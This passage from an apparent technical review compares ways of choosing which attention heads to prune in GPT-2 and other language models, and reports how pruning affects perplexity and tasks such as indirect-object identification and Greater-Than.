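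The random results are harder to interpret because each figure comes from a single random seed, and one critical head could dominate it. A selection that takes 30% of every layer, for example, has roughly a 30% chance of including L0H10. Removing 72 random heads instead of 43 made almost no difference, which is unlikely to be true in general.

The two sets of removed heads also differed in which layers they came from. Ranking by query weights removed mainly late heads, while random selection removed a proportionate share from the first two layers, where the most damaging removals are concentrated. Consistent with this, when 30% or 50% of heads were removed by query weight, the model's intermediate predictions stayed close to the original model's until layer 9, whereas most of the other pruned models in the study diverged at layer 6. Ranking by query weights may therefore have worked well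 mainly because it selected late heads. Comparing it with random removal of the same number of heads from each layer would test this.

Ranking heads by their query weights has a more basic problem. Doubling a head's query weights and biases and halving its key weights and biases leaves its attention scores unchanged but doubles its score in this ranking. Asiaee argues that a pruning score shouldn't depend on such rescaling, and showed in vision networks that it can. The components one common score chose before and after rescaling overlapped no more than random choices would, even though the rescaling didn't change what the networks computed. In practice, the query and key matrices may have similar sizes after training, which would make the problem smaller.

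Some of the damage in both columns may come from losing the heads' average outputs, which Faumi and Sumanathilaka didn't add back to the layers' biases, so their results could overstate how much the model depends on what these heads compute.

### Other sets of heads in GPT-2

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, reports a milder rise. Perplexity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 28.4 to 30.1, 31.6 and 33.4 with 5%, 10% and 20% of heads removed. Removing a random 20% raised it to about 38. At 20%, loss rose by 0.16 nats for the chosen heads and 0.29 for random ones. Below about 12%, random removal sometimes did better than removing the chosen heads.

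The percentages are approximate. Bouchaffra removed one head from every layer at the 5% setting, which is 12 heads, or 8%, and two or three heads per layer at the 20% setting.

Bouchaffra chose heads with an approximation to the Shapley value, but the contribution being averaged isn't a change in loss. For each head, Bouchaffra recorded the position it attended to most and calculated

score = H(i) + ½ Σ I(i; j), summed over the other heads j in the layer

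H(i) is the entropy of that position, which is high if the head attends to many different places. I(i; j) is the information that two heads' positions share. The score doesn't depend on what a head writes. By this score, L0H1 is the most dispensable head in its layer, even though mean-ablating it raised perplexity in the earlier experiment.

The plus sign also conflicts with the paper's own general definition, under which the pair term for joint entropy is −I(i; j). A minus sign would lower the scores of heads that duplicate others, so they would be removed first, but the plus sign raises their scores and makes them less likely to be removed. At 20%, removing the chosen heads still did less damage than removing random ones, but that result can't be attributed to the Shapley value.

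Random removal gives very different results across these studies. In Ryu's study, removing random sets of 18 heads caused an average rise of 1.89 bits (1.31 nats), over four times the rise Bouchaffra reports for removing a larger share of the heads. Ryu measured only the test verbs, half of them in implausible sentences, and these verbs may be unusually sensitive. A figure for "random removal" therefore means little unless the text, the number of draws and the layers are also reported.

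In *Too Big to Fail*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models of different sizes, masking attention heads to imitate the language of people with dementia. They ranked the heads by their gradients on descriptions of a picture, masked equal numbers from the top and bottom of the ranking, and measured log perplexity on descriptions by healthy people.

In GPT-2 small, log perplexity rose almost linearly with the share of heads masked (r² = 0.99). In the two largest GPT-2 models, it stayed fairly flat until 40% to 50% of heads were masked, then rose steeply. Larger GPT-2 models therefore seem to have a larger share of heads to spare.

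Half of the heads removed at each step were the ones ranked most important among those left. If a few heads mattered far more than the rest, the curve should have risen steeply at first and then levelled off. It rose in a straight line instead, so either importance on these descriptions was spread widely across heads, or the gradient ranking didn't put the critical heads at the top.

### Which score should choose the heads?

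| Score | What it uses | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | The head's weights | Harmless rescaling can change it | Beat random heads in GPT-2 small, with one seed |
| Gradient | Slope of the loss at the intact model | Poor for large changes and loses the sign | Beat single-ablation order in translation and BERT |
| Quadratic estimate | Slope and curvature | Adds up only without cross terms | Vision models |
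| Pairwise Shapley, from attention | Positions that heads attend to | Ignores the loss and the head's output | Beat random heads in GPT-2 at 20% |
| Attention to the first token | Share of attention on one position | May miss rare but useful heads | Larger language models |
| Repeated ablation | Loss with earlier choices removed | Needs many runs | GPT-2 and other models |

Surprisingly, Michel and colleagues got a better pruning order from gradients than from actual ablations. This is probably because removing a single head usually changed translation quality too little to distinguish from noise, so much of the ablation order was arbitrary. The gradient score uses the loss, which responds to smaller changes. Ranking heads by the loss after ablation, measured on enough text, might have produced an equally good order.

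The best score may also depend on the model. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026) found that choosing heads by their gradients worked best in RoBERTa-base, a BERT-like model with 144 heads. With half the heads removed, perplexity was 64.74 using gradients and 71.25 using the paper's own score, which is based on weight norms. The weight-based score did best in OPT-6.7B, which is about 50 times larger than GPT-2 small, but the paper has no gradient results for that model at the two higher levels of pruning.

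Heads often attend to the first token when no other token is relevant, and a newer pruning criterion uses this to choose which heads to remove. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed the heads that did this most in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Gemma-3-4B's average accuracy on eight tests fell from 64.8% to 64.1%. It fell to 59.4% with a criterion that combines weights with activations.

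The first-token criterion does less well on average loss. With 25% pruned, it preserved more of Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy than the rival criterion, but it raised perplexity from 7.71 to 20.55, while the rival raised it only to 10.75. Mudarisov and colleagues found that a related classification of heads, by where their largest contributions come from, was useful but model-dependent, and that simpler scores could beat it when they removed many heads.

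It is also unclear how well the first-token score would work in GPT-2 small. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that the model's heads put 42% of their attention on the first token on average, so a high score is not unusual. A head that does something valuable on one token in a hundred and otherwise attends to the first token would look redundant. Sok and colleagues also protected the first and last layers from pruning, so their results don't show whether pruning by this score would remove a head like L0H10.

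These shortcuts are unnecessary for single heads in GPT-2 small, because ablating all 144 one at a time takes only minutes. They are useful for choosing sets of heads to remove and for models with thousands of heads.

### Does a prunable head do nothing?

Faumi and Sumanathilaka also tested whether their pruned models could still do two tasks. One was IOI, where guessing between the two names would be right half the time. The other was Greater-Than, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a later year.

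| Heads removed | IOI, smallest query weights | IOI, random | Greater-Than, smallest query weights | Greater-Than, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 51.4% | 36.4% | 66.1% | 49.9% |
| 50% | 45.7% | 31.0% | 53.5% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 47.9% | 41.6% | 17.7% | 8.2% |

The 43 heads with the smallest query weights included 10 of the 26 in the IOI circuit. Removing them cut the name movers' combined direct contribution to the right answer to 9.2% of its original size and eliminated the negative heads' contribution. L9H6 and L9H9 were not removed, and L9H9 still put 54% of its attention on the right name and only 8% on the repeated one. After half of all heads were removed, the name movers, backup name movers and negative heads contributed nothing. These heads are among those whose removal raises perplexity least, yet they are mostly responsible for choosing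 the right name.

Random pruning instead made the model choose the wrong name more often than the right one. Its accuracy on 300 sentences was 36.4%, more than four standard errors below chance. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute this to the pruning leaving some name movers in place but removing earlier heads that determine where the name movers attend.

They produced a more extreme version by removing 30% of the MLP neurons and no heads. All 26 circuit heads were intact, but L9H6 put 65% of its attention on the repeated name, and IOI accuracy fell to 17.7%. Perplexity was 74.61, about half that of the model with 43 random heads removed, yet that model did better on IOI. Measuring perplexity or checking that the heads were still present would not have revealed the failure.

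The damage depends on the task. Removing the same 43 heads reduced IOI performance to chance but left Greater-Than at 66.1%. The largest direct contributions to Greater-Than come from MLPs, which this pruning didn't touch. The Greater-Than circuit has only six heads, including L10H7 and L11H0, which is one of Huang's top five. L9H1, another of the six, had a larger effect in the head-pruned models than in the intact one, which suggests that it was compensating for other heads.

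These experiments only partly refute the idea that a head does nothing if removing it raises perplexity slightly, because perplexity doubled. They don't show that any group of heads in GPT-2 small has a function even though removing the group doesn't raise perplexity on ordinary text.

### Pruning for a single task

Far more heads can be removed if the model only has to perform one narrow task. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) learned which parts of GPT-2 small each task needs, from whole layers down to single neurons. Their training objective rewarded the right answer and agreement with the original model's predictions, and penalised every part kept.

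| Task | Heads removed | Heads left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 76.4% | 34 | 95.8% |
| Gendered pronouns | 77.8% | 32 | 98.4% |
| Greater-Than | 93.8% | 9 | 99.2% |

In the pronoun task the model has to continue a sentence about Evan with "he" rather than "she".

Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30% of the heads and IOI accuracy fell to chance, while Haider and colleagues removed 76% and it stayed at 96%. Part of the reason is that Haider and colleagues chose which heads to keep for the task. They also replaced each removed head's output with its output on an altered version of the same sentence, such as one with a different starting year, rather than with zeros. That output still carries everything the two sentences share, including their structure. The 9 heads left for Greater-Than are therefore the ones that must respond to the change in the sentence, and they wouldn't necessarily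 be enough if the other 135 were deleted.

DiscoGP, an earlier method in the same comparison, did use zeros. It removed 59% of the heads, along with some weights and connections, and kept 93.1% accuracy on IOI. But the divergence between its predictions and the original model's was 6.7 nats, compared with 0.47 for Haider and colleagues' method. The pruned model could still rank "Mary" above "John", but its predictions had otherwise changed almost completely, so high accuracy on IOI doesn't mean that a pruned model is still useful for ordinary text.

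### Learned gates on general text

The most direct answer would be the smallest number of heads GPT-2 small needs to keep its loss on ordinary text at the original level. Nobody appears to have published that number, either with retraining or with learned gates and fixed weights.

There is a result for GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four models, with 1,200 heads. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, froze its weights and learned one on-or-off gate for each head by minimising

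max(0, gated loss − original loss) + λ × (sum of the gates' soft values)

The first term is zero as long as the loss doesn't rise, and the second pushes gates to close. On WikiText-103, only 471 heads (39%) remained, and perplexity on held-out text from the same dataset fell from 10.08 to 9.16. Keeping 471 random heads instead raised perplexity to an average of 146.82 over five draws.

The fall in perplexity suggests that the gates adapted the model to Wikipedia. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro learned the gates on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a different set of 642 heads remained. Heads that are unnecessary for one text may therefore matter for another.

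Their main experiment shows one such use. Before pruning, the model could continue 5,590 passages from its training data word for word when given the first 16 tokens. After pruning removed 729 heads that were dispensable as measured by average loss on Wikipedia text, it could continue only 315.

GPT-2 small probably can't lose as large a share of its heads. Li and colleagues found that its log perplexity rises steadily as more heads are masked, while GPT-2 XL's stays nearly flat at first, although they deliberately included important heads among those they masked. Learning a gate for each of the 144 heads would take little compute, and repeating this with several kinds of text would show which heads always survive. Training the weights as well would probably leave fewer heads, as it did for Voita and colleagues, but those heads might then do jobs they didn't do in the original model.
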